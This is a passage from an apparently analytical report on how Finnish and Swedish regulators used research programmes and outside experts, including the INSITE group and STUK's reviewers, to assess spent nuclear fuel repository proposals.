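Besides the ten foreigners, four Finnish institutes gave STUK statements on the application: VTT, the Geological Survey of Finland, and laboratories at the Helsinki University of Technology and the University of Helsinki. All four had taken part in a publicly funded research programme on nuclear waste. STUK said it had become more confident that the repository could meet the requirements, partly because of the programme's research and Posiva's studies.

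The programme started in 1989 as JYT. Its purpose was to support the authorities in dealing with spent fuel, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry (2002), which paid for most of JYT's last stage. The programme became KYT in 2002 and ran under that name, in periods of four or five years, until 2022. The ministry then planned to merge it with SAFIR, the reactor safety research programme, into a joint programme for 2023 to 2028, SAFER2028.

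Since December 2003 the Nuclear Energy Act has set out the programme's aim, which is to ensure that the authorities have enough nuclear expertise and facilities available to compare the different ways of managing nuclear waste. The aim is therefore to have experts available, whatever they find. *KYT2014* (Rasilainen, Hutri and Avolahti, 2014), a joint paper from VTT, STUK and the ministry, states that the programme does not fund topics that belong directly to the duties of the waste producers or the authorities. Posiva therefore cannot use it for its own research, and STUK has to pay for its reviews in some other way.

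The waste producers pay for the research through a levy, which reached a research group in the following steps in the 2011 to 2014 programme:

1. Each producer has an assessed liability, the estimated cost of dealing with its waste. Every year it pays 0.08 per cent of this amount, so a company with a liability of €1 billion would pay €800,000.
2. The money goes into the State Nuclear Waste Management Fund.
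3. The ministry appoints a steering group, with a chair from the ministry or STUK, which writes the framework for the whole period and can suggest priorities for each year.
4. Research groups answer a yearly call. Three support groups, two of them with chairs from STUK, judge the proposals on their relevance, cooperation with others, training of new experts, past efficiency and realistic costs.
5. The groups that win grants often add money of their own. A support group follows each project, and the results are public.

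In 2013 the Fund paid about €1.8 million to 32 projects and the institutes added about €1 million. This paid for 25 person-years, so an average project had a grant of about €56,000 and less than one full-time researcher. The Fund's contribution later rose to about €1.9 million a year, according to KYT2022's *Research programme*, a page on the programme's website. That is roughly twice what SSM spends on waste research, although the Finnish programme also covers waste from operating and dismantling reactors. The larger difference is that SSM decides what research to commission, whereas STUK has seats and chair positions in a programme that belongs to the ministry.

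In 2013, 23 per cent of the Fund's money went to research on clay, 19 per cent to research on the canister and 39 per cent to other safety research, especially on microbes and on how radioactive substances move. The programme also covered social science and alternatives such as reprocessing and deep boreholes, in case Finland did not carry out disposal as planned. One group of projects was meant to teach new experts how to compile and assess a safety case by working on one, much as SKI's staff had learned from Project-90.

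### What the evaluators found

Outside experts evaluated the programme for the ministry in 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022. The 2012 panel found that the results were in proportion to the funding and that the topics were reasonably well spread. It accepted that the programme had produced new experts but could not get systematic figures on how many.

The most detailed criticism came from a team of six, mostly from abroad, in *SAFIR2022 Program, KYT2022 Program and SAFER2028 Draft Framework External Evaluation Report* (Dubois, Ek and colleagues, 2022). The team was impressed by how much good research the groups produced for little money. But in interviews, intended users of the research said that its main benefit was the trained graduates, and that the findings were not always a strong return on the money. STUK's staff also valued the programme for the graduates it trained.

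One team studied microbes in clay under conditions so unlike a repository that the evaluators thought the results could hardly be used in a safety case. Another team studied radium with zeolites, minerals that are not part of Posiva's design. The evaluators also found that researchers had already settled most of the important questions on some subjects, such as the clay, and that new projects on them mainly maintained skills. They were more positive about a project on whether sulphide can crack copper under stress, which grew out of a Japanese paper from 2008. The project's researchers had worked closely with the organisations that needed the answer.

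The evaluators blamed weak contact for many of the remaining problems. Posiva seemed entirely disengaged from the evaluation of the research, and STUK's staff appeared to see themselves mainly as judges of finished reports. The evaluators recommended that STUK give the ministry an annual ranked list of the skills it would need, and that both STUK and Posiva help define projects from the start.

That advice has a drawback when applied to Posiva, because research that Posiva helps to frame will probably be more useful for its safety case but less likely to challenge it. The 2017 evaluators had asked the programme to encourage research that would challenge the safety case, but the 2022 evaluators doubted the practical value of new questions about the canister material so close to the operating licence. If the purpose is to give the authorities a second opinion, STUK is a better choice than Posiva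 to ask the questions.

The evidence for the claim about training is also weaker than it should be. In 2022 the evaluators received yearly figures for degrees and publications from the reactor programme but not from KYT, although the 2012 panel had noticed the same gap. The available figures are modest, with KYT projects producing four doctoral theses in 2011 and 2012 combined. That may be enough for a country with one repository, but a 2017 survey found that Finland was not meeting the demand for people with master's degrees in the field.

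### VTT on both sides

VTT received half of the Fund's waste research money in 2013, three times as much as the next institute, and the programme's coordinator came from VTT. VTT's researchers had also been working for the companies and for STUK.

| For the power companies | For STUK | In the public programme |
|---|---|---|
| Made the safety assessment TILA-99 for Posiva | Gave a statement on the 1999 application | Carried out half of the funded research in 2013 |
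| Calculated the radioactivity of the spent fuel | Reviewed how Posiva planned to manufacture the canisters | Supplied the coordinator, chosen by competitive bidding |
| Assessed the health risks of transporting it | Reviewed the literature on copper corrosion and creep | Houses a nuclear safety centre that the programme helped to finance |

Sometimes the same people worked on both sides. Vuori wrote *JYT* (1992), the public programme's annual report for 1991, and an S. Vuori, almost certainly the same person, had co-written a safety analysis for the power companies in 1985. Vieno and Nordman, who wrote TILA-99, also worked with Vuori and the public programme's later coordinator on *Final report of the project Performance Assessment and Economic Evaluation* (Rasilainen, Anttila and colleagues), a VTT report on nuclear waste management.

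In 1999 STUK seems to have handled VTT's conflict of interest by dividing the work. Foreign experts did the detailed reviews of TILA-99, while VTT's manufacturing specialists reviewed the canister. The specialists concluded that more research was needed on forms of corrosion and slow deformation that could make a canister fail early. STUK also stated openly that VTT had made TILA-99 for Posiva. STUK's summary counts VTT's energy unit among four institutes that knew of no facts against the concept, but the unit's general statement carries little independent weight because VTT had made the concept's central safety assessment. In Sweden, SSM later went further and screened its experts for past work connected with SKB. STUK would have lost much of the Finnish expertise if it had done the same, and it hired VTT again for independent modelling when Posiva applied to build the repository.

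The 2022 evaluators were concerned about who awarded the research programmes' funding. Their clearest finding was about the reactor programme, SAFIR2022, where research organisations sat on the management board. The evaluators understood that these members had no direct say in awards, but saw at least the appearance of a conflict of interest and the impression that VTT had an advantage. University researchers told them that it was hard to compete with VTT, and budget cuts hurt small groups more. The draft plan for SAFER2028 took researchers out of the management group, which the evaluators supported. They also suggested opening laboratories built with the Fund's money to other institutes, and perhaps judging proposals without the applicants' names.

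These changes make the competition for grants fairer, but they do not give STUK a separate pool of experts. VTT's web article *National research programme develops Finnish nuclear waste management expertise* presents the programme as a source of research independent of the licence holders, but also reports that VTT, STUK and the power companies all employ people who trained in it. A Finnish reviewer may therefore have learned the subject in the same projects as the Finnish modeller whose work they are checking, and may tend to overlook the same things.

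## Outside experts follow the site investigations as they happen, 2001 to 2009

### Why SKI did not wait for the application

In December 2000 SKB named three areas where it wanted to look for a repository site. One dropped out in April 2002, after the municipal council voted against the project. That year SKB began detailed investigations at the other two, Forsmark and an area near Oskarshamn, where it later chose Laxemar. For six years its teams drilled boreholes, sampled groundwater and tested the rock, all from the surface. In June 2009 SKB chose Forsmark.

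SKI expected SKB's licence application around 2007. Until then its main formal task was to review SKB's research programme every three years, and it could have waited for the finished safety case. It decided to follow the fieldwork instead. *INSITE Summary Report* (Chapman, Bath and colleagues, 2010) gives SKI's reasons. SKI thought the amount of information would make it very difficult to get to know the sites afterwards, and that it would then struggle to advise the Government within a reasonable time. It also wanted to find gaps and misunderstandings while SKB could still correct them, because some data cannot be collected from a deep borehole later. Finally, it wanted to be sure that SKB was using suitable methods and managing its data well, which is hard to judge from a finished report.

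SKB produced far more reports than SKI's advisers had foreseen. By August 2009 the investigations had generated about 1,746, of which 1,360 mostly contained site data and 380 mostly contained analysis and modelling. Reading one every working day would have taken a person about seven years. The advisers, who had followed the work from the start, gave up reading everything within two years. After that they reviewed the main reports and looked into the supporting ones when they wanted to check a point.

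### Six advisers who could not speak for the regulator

SKI met its consultants in November 2001 to hear SKB's plans, and in February 2002 it set up a group called INSITE (Independent Site Investigation Tracking and Evaluation). Neil Chapman, based in Switzerland, chaired it. Adrian Bath from Britain covered groundwater chemistry and Joel Geier from the United States covered groundwater flow. Two Swedes, Ove Stephansson and Sven Tirén, covered rock engineering and geology. Chin-Fu Tsang, also from the United States, looked at how the site data would feed into the safety assessment. All six worked for consulting firms, and most apparently owned theirs.

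Under its terms of reference, INSITE was to comment on SKB's methods and data, its interpretations of the sites, and the models it built from them, including alternative models. INSITE was also to tell SKI which tools SKI would need to evaluate the data itself and which questions to put to SKB. Members could ask SKI to bring in other specialists. They could also speak to third parties as individuals if they made clear that they were not speaking for SKI.

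The group held sixteen meetings, two or three a year, each lasting two or three days. SKI's staff attended. Most meetings came with a separate full day at which SKB presented its latest results, concentrating on one site and giving a short update on the other. Once the fieldwork was well under way, 50 to 80 people attended these presentations, which sometimes made it hard to talk freely. SKB's own outside review group usually came too, but could ask only for clarification.

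INSITE could not give SKB formal feedback. It reported to SKI, which decided what to raise with SKB at consultation meetings that INSITE did not attend. Those meetings were the only official channel between regulator and company during the investigations. This arrangement left SKI free to reject something later, because an adviser's informal approval did not commit the regulator. INSITE also put on record that its silence did not mean agreement.

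The ban was looser in practice. After reviewing a major document, INSITE often explained to SKB what it was advising SKI, so that specialists could discuss complicated matters directly. Chapman and colleagues thought that a one-way flow of information was not always logical, since a criticism left unspoken might come up years later in the licence review.

### Field reviews and expert meetings

INSITE members also carried out seven reviews in the field or the laboratory between 2003 and 2006, on subjects such as groundwater sampling, fracture mapping and rock stress measurement. They first called these visits audits, which caused confusion because SKB was then introducing a quality management system with its own formal audits, and INSITE had no authority to audit anyone. Late in 2003 the group admitted that the term was wrong and changed it to "field technical reviews".

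The procedure also changed. INSITE had planned only to send SKB its comments, with questions from SKI to follow if necessary. Later, SKI agreed the scope of each review with SKB beforehand and required a formal response. The reviewer sent SKB a draft so that SKB could correct misunderstandings before the report was finished. Important points went onto the group's list of issues. The SR 97 panel had not shown SKB a draft, but for a visit lasting a few days, correcting mistakes probably mattered more than avoiding the appearance of a concession. The members who took part considered these reviews one of the best ways to understand a problem, because they could discuss it with the people doing the measurements.

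The expert meetings were for arguments that needed more time. SKI and SKB chose the subjects jointly and brought together between 5 and 20 scientists for a day. INSITE members attended 21 of these meetings between April 2004 and May 2009, including five on groundwater chemistry. The purpose was for each side to know where the other's specialists stood, and nobody had to agree at the end. SKB wrote the minutes, and both sides approved them.

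### A list of issues that grew to 118 pages

At its second meeting, in November 2002, INSITE sorted its concerns into two tables. Category A held important matters that SKB and SKI had to resolve soon or keep watching throughout, and Category B held less pressing ones. SKB replied in writing to some of the Category A issues, which let INSITE close or reclassify most of those. INSITE then added the replies and its own comments to the list, and updated it after every meeting.

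| Date | Form of the list | Size |
|---|---|---|
| November 2002 | Two tables, by importance | 18 Category A and 12 Category B issues |
| March 2006 | Tracking Issues List, divided into seven subject areas | 118 pages; 49 Category A issues, 21 of them open |
| October 2006 | Consolidated Review Issues | 20 issues |
| December 2008 | Final version of the consolidated list | 22 issues, all closed |

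For some issues, INSITE and SKB exchanged comments up to six times. The list had no formal status, so an issue counted as settled only if SKI and SKB recorded that decision at a consultation meeting. The lack of formal status probably made it easier for SKB to leave questions unanswered. In the middle years, SKB returned so many entries with "no comment" that SKI asked it to take the list more seriously. Chapman and colleagues thought SKI should have formally requested full replies from the start.

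In October 2006 SKB had perhaps one full field season left, so INSITE merged the issues still open into 20 broader ones. It expected SKB to deal with each of them to SKI's satisfaction before applying for a licence. The old list remained as a record of where each new issue came from. SKB's replies became much fuller, and by December 2008 INSITE had closed all 22.

INSITE called an issue "closed" when it understood SKB's approach, reasoning and position, whether or not it agreed with them. It then turned the issues into a set of questions for reviewing SKB's final reports. INSITE closed all 22 issues, but that count overstates how much it had settled.

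### Alternative models, from 2001 to 2010

The first issue on the consolidated list was alternative conceptual models, meaning different descriptions of the same site that fit most or all of the data, with no good reason to prefer one. It was also one of the oldest issues, and INSITE never fully resolved it. SITE-94 had left SKI with two such models of groundwater, and SKI could not choose between them using the Äspö data. At the preparatory meeting in November 2001, before fieldwork started, the advisers noticed that SKB seemed to be planning a single model of each site, with variants. They asked SKB to identify competing models, test them, and use the results to guide the fieldwork.

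SKB thought its way of building site models already did this. INSITE disagreed, and by 2003 it could explain why more precisely. SKB seemed to believe in one best model with uncertainties around it, and planned to record those uncertainties one parameter at a time and combine them later, in the safety assessment. INSITE expected several models to be about equally likely. Within each model, the fractures, water pressures and salinity have to fit together, and a modeller who combines separate uncertainties afterwards will have trouble keeping them consistent. The group devoted its first technical report to the subject, distinguishing an alternative model from a variant, which only adjusts some of the properties or details, and from a refinement, which replaces an older version.

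The timing mattered because testing a different model can require different measurements. If two maps of the fractures both fit the boreholes drilled so far but differ elsewhere in the rock, another borehole or a pumping test there may show which is wrong. After the fieldwork has ended, the company can only run its calculations with both maps and see how much the results differ.

The issue came up repeatedly without a real answer until late 2006, when SKB replied at length. It denied assuming that there was a best model, and argued that very different interpretations become less plausible as data accumulate. It also pointed to SR-Can, the trial safety case it had just published. SR-Can calculated the risk at Forsmark with three groundwater models, one that treated the rock as a continuous material and two that represented networks of fractures. SKB gave the models equal probability but assessed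 the total risk for the highest-risk alternatives, because averaging over many harmless ones would make the risk look smaller than it might be.

SKB said the choice between these models had strong implications for the risk. That supported INSITE's view that the choice deserved attention, but SKB's reply came too late for competing models to shape the fieldwork. INSITE said it understood SKB's position and was waiting for convincing examples.

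In 2010 Chapman and colleagues still described the issue as only partially resolved. SKB's final description of Forsmark relied on one way of modelling how water moves through the small fractures between the large zones. SKB had tried other geometries for these fractures but had not worked out how they would affect the flow of water. A model in which water runs along channels within the fractures could fit the data equally well, yet predict very different chemistry around the canisters and very different movement of radioactive substances. The group asked SSM to make sure that SKB tested such models in SR-Site, and warned that the issue could be overlooked between the site description and the safety case.

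### Where the advice changed SKB's work, and where it did not

INSITE had more success with large-scale tests. In early 2004 it pointed out that many of SKB's measurements covered between 10 centimetres and 2 metres of rock, while the models covered the whole site. It wanted SKB to test larger volumes, for instance by releasing a tracer in one borehole and checking for it in another. SKB objected that more than one explanation can always fit the result of a tracer test. INSITE agreed, but saw this as a reason to interpret the tests with several models.

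SKB then planned tests over distances of 50 to 500 metres, which prolonged the fieldwork at both sites. The tests confirmed that large fracture zones were connected as SKB had modelled. The tracer results as a whole suggested that the rock held tracers back by diffusion substantially more than expected from SKB's laboratory values. SKB did not know which processes caused this, or whether all of them would matter over the lifetime of a repository, and planned further modelling. SKB might have run some of these tests anyway, but according to the written record, INSITE asked for them before SKB had plans on this scale.

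The dispute about rock stress ended without agreement. High horizontal stress can make rock flake off the walls of the canister holes, and it limits how the tunnels can run. SKB measured the stress at Forsmark by overcoring, which means drilling around a small instrumented hole and recording how the freed rock expands, and by forcing water into the rock until fractures open. In a large campaign in 2006, only 30 per cent of the water tests gave usable results, and these indicated lower stresses than overcoring did. SKB trusted the overcoring, but in late 2008 INSITE concluded that the water tests were more reliable and that the stresses were about normal for this kind of rock. Although the regulator's advisers were more optimistic than the company, they thought it sensibly cautious for SKB to carry both results into the design. SKB planned to measure again as it dug down.

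INSITE also took SKB's side in an argument about where to put the repository. A 2001 study for SKI had suggested that escaping substances would have a much longer route to the surface from a site well inland, where groundwater tends to flow downwards, than from one on the coast. SKB had by then dropped an inland candidate, Hultsfred. INSITE replied that fracture zones break the flow into local cells, and that no feasible measurement could confirm the long regional routes in the model. This geological argument was well within the members' expertise.

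But the group also said that finding a site that is both safe and politically achievable is a fragile process, and that choosing one from technical maps seemed naive, or at best one input among many. SKB could have made the same argument. Siting strategy was outside INSITE's mandate, and its members had been in regular contact with SKB's scientists for several years. Their view may have been correct, but on this point they were not giving SKI an independent check.

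### Three teams review SR-Can

INSITE covered only the rock below the surface. SSI, which was responsible for doses to people and the environment, set up a second, slightly smaller group called OVERSITE to follow SKB's work on the surface and the ground just beneath it. In 2002 SSI also hired the British consultancy Quintessa to review SKB's plans and to model what happens where deep groundwater comes up into lakes and the sea. Egan, Thorne and colleagues (2003), in *Analysis of Critical Issues in Biosphere Assessment Modelling and Site Investigation*, found SKB's models mostly robust, but in two cases a different assumption raised the dose to certain groups about tenfold. One of these assumptions was that the water seeped up through the bottom sediment, which collects radioactive substances, before it reached the lake.

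SKI formed a third group, BRITE, for the canister and the clay, which are among the repository's man-made parts, or engineered barriers. BRITE became firmly established only in the last two years of INSITE's work, and the two groups did not exchange meeting records until then.

The authorities brought these strands together to review SR-Can, which SKB published in November 2006. SR-Can applied the methods that SKB intended to use in SR-Site to both candidate sites, and the authorities wanted to tell SKB what to improve before it applied. They engaged three international teams:

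- INSITE and OVERSITE jointly examined how SKB had used its site data, and whether the data would be good enough for SR-Site.
- Savage, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *International Expert Review of SR-Can*, a group of six, reviewed the engineered barriers.
- A team of five reviewed the method of the safety assessment, including how SKB selected scenarios, handled uncertainty and calculated risk.

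The site team sent SKB written questions early in 2007, received written answers, and then spent a full day with SKB at hearings in March. The methodology team, which was assigned to compare SKB's methods with the state of the art in other countries and with Swedish regulations, worked in much the same way. None of the teams evaluated whether the repository would be safe or whether a site was acceptable (Sagar 2008, *International Expert Review of Sr-Can*). The authorities had set the same limit for the SR 97 panel seven years before, but this time they had specialists who already knew the sites.

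The three teams worked independently, but their members came from a small circle. Chapman chaired INSITE and also sat on the methodology team. Michael Egan, who had worked on SSI's Quintessa study, and Roger Wilmot, who had written SKI's study of expert judgement, were on the methodology team too. This is an efficient way to use people who know the subject, but it means that the opinions in the three reports are not entirely separate.

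In addition to the teams' reviews, the authorities commissioned reviews from consultants, published in SKI's *Review of SKB's Safety Assessment SR-Can* (2008), and calculations of their own, published in SKI's *Independent Calculations for the SRCan Assessment* (2008). They also invited views from municipalities and non-governmental organisations. Dverstorp and Strömberg (2008) then set out the authorities' joint position in *SKI's and SSI's review of SKB's safety report SR-Can*. The authorities drew on the experts' opinions but were not bound by them.

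SKB's response to this review was much more systematic than its response to INSITE's list. It reprinted the authorities' findings in full, marked the points it needed to consider, and explained under each one how SR-Site had dealt with it. SKB had used earlier versions of the resulting document for planning. It was probably more systematic this time because the SR-Can review was issued by the two authorities that would judge the application.

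### INSITE's verdict on itself

INSITE's own six members, who had spent some eight years on the project, wrote the assessment of it in the summary report. Their main claim was that INSITE would save the regulators possibly two years in the licence review, because SSM could go straight to the main arguments, knowing which parts of the site description were weak, instead of starting from the raw data. They also believed that a review team starting from scratch could not have reached the same depth of understanding.

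Nobody can check the figure of two years, because there is no second Swedish review, done without INSITE, to compare. The members made the estimate before SKB applied, when they expected the authorities and the Government together to need about two years to respond. SSM gave its opinion in January 2018, almost seven years after the application. The review might have taken even longer without INSITE.

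The second claim is easier to believe, and the group's comments on Laxemar show why. INSITE noticed that SKB's report on its confidence in the site descriptions used identical text about uncertainties for both sites, although the sites differ greatly. It also knew that SKB had started late at Laxemar and drilled few boreholes where the repository would go. Chapman and colleagues nevertheless thought this was highly unlikely to have affected SKB's choice of Forsmark, where the rock has far fewer water-carrying fractures. Given time, a newcomer could have found these weaknesses too, but would have had more trouble deciding whether they mattered.

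The summary report does not give the cost. Sixteen meetings of two or three days, with six members, add up to about one person-year. The reading, the field reviews and the 44 technical reports that the group issued between 2003 and 2007 would have taken much more time. SKI made those reports available on request but did not print them or send them out routinely.

The members were frank about what had gone wrong:

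- The expert meetings had cleared up misunderstandings that might otherwise have surfaced during the licence review, when SKB could no longer collect the missing data. Chapman and colleagues thought they should have started sooner. They date the first to three years into the investigations, although their own list has two in April 2004, and the meetings became frequent only in the fifth year.
- Separate groups for the deep rock and the surface were inefficient. INSITE and OVERSITE worked closely together only on SR-Can, although some questions, such as where groundwater enters and leaves the rock, belonged to both. The members would have preferred one group.
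- From 2007, staff changes and preparations for the merger of SKI and SSI distracted the authorities. INSITE kept going because its members were experienced by then and already had clear terms of reference.

The split may have done more harm than the members suggest. INSITE's review of the final Forsmark description found a significant weakness in SKB's explanation of how shallow groundwater flows and how it passes between the rock and the surface. This subject lay on the boundary between the two groups' responsibilities. SKB was responsible for the weakness, but the groups seldom met, so they were not well placed to press SKB about it.

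INSITE deliberately distanced itself from SKB towards the end. Both sides had benefited from their open discussions, but SKB's teams had also used them to get the advisers' reactions to ideas that SSM would later have to judge. By the end of 2008 SKB was writing the reports that would support its application, and INSITE considered it no longer appropriate to discuss them informally. The last information meeting took place that December, and INSITE's later reviews were meant mainly for SSM's own use. Stopping the meetings made the regulator's position clearer, but it could not undo six years of contact. At the end of the summary, INSITE warmly thanks SKB for access it was not required to give.

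In its final opinion, INSITE thought that SKB had enough information of good enough quality to apply for a licence, and it saw nothing about Forsmark itself that would argue against granting one. It was less satisfied with SKB's account of how the site would change over the next 100,000 years. SKB had also not presented a clear plan for investigations during construction, so INSITE recommended that SSM make one a condition of the licence.

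### The same experts in Finland

Four of INSITE's six members, Chapman, Bath, Geier and Stephansson, also formed STUK's core group of outside geoscientists. They had advised STUK since the decision in principle (Chapman, Bath and colleagues, 2015, *The disposal site and underground construction*), so for several years they were following both companies at once. They visited ONKALO, Posiva's underground research facility at Olkiluoto, with STUK's inspectors. They later reviewed TURVA-2012 and found nothing that should stop STUK from giving a positive opinion.

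This had clear advantages for a small regulator. Both companies planned the same design in similar old rock, and hardly anyone outside SKB had spent as long as these four on how to investigate such a site. They could see where one company had done better than the other. Finland was ahead in one respect, because Posiva was already digging, and INSITE had visited ONKALO as a group in June 2005 to learn what happens when a company moves underground. The four also brought their Swedish experience to Finland. The 2015 report calls for better stress measurements from Posiva and for tests of alternative models of water flow, both of which had been on INSITE's list. It also notes that few organisations besides Posiva and SKB had ever used the instrument they relied on to measure flow.

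The drawback is that these four could repeat in Finland any oversight or misjudgment they made in Sweden. For example, if they are wrong that hydraulic tests measure rock stress better than overcoring, both regulators may get the same wrong advice, and the regulators' agreement would look like confirmation. SSM's screening of experts for past work connected with SKB would not have caught this problem, because the four had no such link. Their Finnish report was also a consensus document, which Chapman compiled and the others approved, so a reader cannot tell whether any of them had doubts.

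STUK had some protection because other specialists reviewed the reports on seismology, structural geology, construction, glaciation and the flow of water in fractured rock, and took part in workshops with Posiva. Sweden had Tirén and Tsang, who were not part of the Finnish group. The authorities could also use their own staff and commissioned calculations to find mistakes that did not depend on anyone's reading of a borehole.

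Sharing the experts was probably the right choice for two small countries, since the alternative was to hire people with less experience of this kind of rock. But it means the two regulators' conclusions about their sites don't independently confirm each other. An easy improvement would have been to add a newcomer to each group every few years and ask them to write their comments before hearing the others'.

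## STUK prepares for and reviews the construction licence application, 2006 to 2015

### Keeping the key expertise and buying the rest

The four geoscientists whom STUK shared with Sweden were part of a much larger group that it assembled for Posiva's application to build the repository. STUK began preparing in 2006 by assessing the gaps in its knowledge and estimating the resources the review would take. *How to ensure regulator readiness for license application review*, a talk by the STUK official Heinonen to senior regulators from other countries, reports that STUK decided to keep the key expertise in-house and accepted that it would also need outsiders.

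The above-ground encapsulation plant was the easier half of the review because the work there resembles work at other nuclear facilities. STUK had detailed rules for such work and engineers who knew reactors, so it trained those engineers to review the plant's systems and operational safety.

There was no such pool of specialists in safety after closure. STUK planned a procurement programme for outside experts and signed agreements with several foreign specialists and with VTT, even though VTT had previously worked for Posiva. These experts were to support the review and do independent modelling.

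STUK's staff also gained practice underground. Posiva started digging ONKALO in 2004, and because the tunnel would later become the way into the repository, STUK supervised it like part of a nuclear facility. No other regulator had a procedure that STUK could copy. *Regulatory Oversight of Disposal Facility Construction and Component Fabrication* (Heinonen, Paltemaa and Hämäläinen, 2014) reports that STUK reviewed Posiva's plans in 2003 with the help of four international expert groups, and inspected the excavation about every two weeks once digging started. The main concerns were groundwater leaking into the tunnel, damage to the surrounding rock, and foreign materials such as cement. All of these can weaken the barriers after closure, so the inspectors learned about long-term safety by watching the excavation.

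The arrangement also had a drawback. Heinonen and his co-authors acknowledge that digging ONKALO already amounted to building the repository. By the time Posiva applied for a construction licence, it had almost finished excavating a 4.6-kilometre access tunnel under STUK's supervision. STUK could still have advised against the licence, but that would have meant rejecting a project it had overseen for eight years.

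### The rehearsal and the review plan

The ministry required Posiva to submit a draft of its application by the end of 2009, three years before the real one, so that the authorities could see Posiva's progress. STUK reviewed the draft in 2010 and used it to test its review process and organisation. Heinonen thought the exercise gave both STUK and Posiva a more concrete idea of what a licence application contains and helped STUK organise the actual review.

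STUK had been commenting on parts of the safety case since 2001. It kept a list of key safety concerns, updated its position on each, and discussed them regularly with Posiva so that Posiva could address them before applying. According to Heinonen and colleagues, STUK noticed after a while that working through individual concerns often did not improve its overall understanding, and that their connection with safety was sometimes unclear. For example, reviewers could spend months on how accurately an instrument measures water flow without knowing whether a better value would change the dose. INSITE's list of issues in Sweden had grown in much the same way.

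STUK therefore wrote a review plan that started from the safety requirements. The plan divided each subject, such as the disposal site, into review areas, and each area into topics. STUK entered its earlier observations and expectations of the application under these headings and linked them to the requirements. All the experts worked from the same plan, and STUK meant to give its final safety evaluation the same structure. Reviewers could then read a specialist's comment on the clay alongside the requirement it affected and other people's comments on the same point. The plan concentrated on safety after closure and dealt only briefly with subjects that had detailed regulations, such as the management system.

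The plan depended on the quality of the requirements behind it, and these were still changing. STUK had let Posiva write its application from the latest drafts of the new safety guides, but it kept revising them during 2013 and published them that year, after Posiva had applied. The application therefore could not have matched the final text everywhere. Reviewers who work down from the requirements may also miss a problem that nobody foresaw when the requirements were written. Heinonen listed the choice between a top-down and a bottom-up review among the decisions a regulator has to make in advance. STUK in effect did some of both, because its outside specialists were still free to raise any concern.

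### Two years of review

Posiva applied on 28 December 2012. Heinonen's talk gives the stages that followed:

| Stage | Dates | What STUK did |
|---|---|---|
| Initial review | January to April 2013 | Checked whether the application was complete enough to review in detail |
| Detailed review | May 2013 to August 2014 | Examined the documents and sent Posiva information requests |
| Conclusions on each area | October 2013 to February 2015 | Decided on each document, using its own detailed guides |
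| Overall conclusions | June 2014 to February 2015 | Wrote the safety assessment and statement, using the Government's decree |

Most documents passed STUK's initial review, but STUK sent some back, most importantly those that ranked the facility's systems by safety significance. Posiva had to reconsider the basis for that ranking and, where necessary, update its descriptions of the encapsulation systems. The stages overlapped more than the table shows, since STUK was still finishing its initial review of the post-closure safety case around the end of 2013.

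STUK (2012) had aimed to complete its review in one and a half years, and the ministry had asked for STUK's statement by the end of June 2014. A few days before that deadline, STUK (2014) announced that it needed six more months because of late material from Posiva. Posiva delivered its documents in several batches during 2013 and 2014. It made some of the updates in response to STUK's requests and others because its own design work was still going on. STUK sent its statement on 11 February 2015, one day after it approved the post-closure safety case.

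While the experts read the documents, STUK also inspected Posiva and its suppliers. It looked at safety culture, resources, competence and Posiva's supply chain management. STUK used the inspections to check whether Posiva could do what it had promised in the documents, which mattered because the company was moving from research to construction.

Heinonen and colleagues reported that 60 to 70 people spent about 13 person-years on the review in 2013. Heinonen's later talk gave about 70 experts and about 20 person-years for the two active years of the review. Both figures probably count STUK's staff and outside experts together, which would put about 7 person-years in 2014 and early 2015. The earlier paper could be read as counting only outsiders, because it describes the 60 to 70 people as "supporting" the review directly after mentioning VTT and the foreign experts. But if outsiders alone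 had used 13 person-years in 2013, only 7 would remain for their work in 2014 and for all the work of STUK's own staff.

The review took 20 person-years from 70 people, or a little over three months each, spread over two years. Most of them must have been part-time contributors who knew one subject, and a much smaller number of STUK's staff had to combine what they wrote. The total is less than a tenth of the more than 250 person-years that STUK reportedly put into the project since 2000. If both figures count the same kind of work, STUK put far more work into following the project than into reviewing the application.

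### Recalculating Posiva's cases

Between 2010 and 2012 STUK set out to develop its own capability for safety analysis. The modelling it paid for included independent calculations of cases that Posiva had prepared. STUK (2015), in the safety assessment attached to its statement, reported that the results did not deviate significantly from Posiva's.

Posiva's base scenario assumes that one canister has a manufacturing defect and that all the other barriers work as intended. For the period beyond 10,000 years, the calculated releases were about 10,000 times below the limits. When Posiva assumed that barriers performed worse, the releases were still about 1,000 times below the limits. The independent calculations make it unlikely that Posiva made a serious numerical error in the cases they covered.

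The reruns are much less useful for judging whether Posiva had chosen the right cases. In SITE-94, SKI got very different values from SKB's borehole tests because it reinterpreted the measurements. STUK's modellers reran Posiva's cases, probably with much of Posiva's data, so they would not have found a difference of that kind. STUK's reviewers found the weakness in Posiva's choice of cases by reading its documents. They concluded that Posiva's method did not show that it had systematically covered the developments that matter for safety, and they wanted Posiva to look more carefully at faults in barriers other than the canister. STUK would probably have learned more from its modellers if it had also given them cases of its own, such as a group of deposition holes with badly installed clay.

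### What the geoscientists asked for

The geoscience group's work shows how outside advice reached STUK's decision. STUK gave the four members the same template, and each assessed the documents in his own field, with considerable overlap between them. In May 2014 they met to pick out the key issues and agree on common positions. Chapman then condensed their comments into the consensus report. STUK's staff could presumably still consult the individual templates.

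The group found Posiva's work to be generally of a very high standard. It sorted its requests into those Posiva should meet before construction in the rock meant for disposal, those it should meet before the operating licence application, and those for longer-term research. Chapman and colleagues had trouble separating the last two categories, because nobody can judge "sufficient progress" until the operating licence application arrives.

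Six demands fell into the first category. One was for better monitoring, with clearer levels at which Posiva would have to act and a reporting programme agreed with STUK. The other five concerned the rock and the design, and several involved Posiva's rock classification system, a set of criteria and measurements for deciding where a tunnel or canister hole may go.

| What the group wanted before construction in the disposal rock | What STUK's assessment of February 2015 required |
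|---|---|
| Design requirements that Posiva can measure, without vague words such as "low" and "limited" | Justify the design requirements for the rock before construction; give every performance target a measurable criterion before the operating licence application |
| A rock classification system with clearer limits on water inflow, a handbook for users and planned hold points | Finalise the procedures before construction; prove the system's reliability with the first deposition tunnels |
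| A strategy for design decisions, including the distance to keep from major fracture zones | Give better grounds for those distances in the operating licence application |
| Plans for a better model of rock stress, with new measurements as soon as work resumed in ONKALO | Reduce specific uncertainties about rock stress before construction |
| A wide-ranging review of the groundwater programme, more tests of the main flow-measuring tool, and an alternative model of water flow | Check the reliability of the measuring techniques; compare the fracture model with measurements from the tunnels during construction; take alternative models into account |

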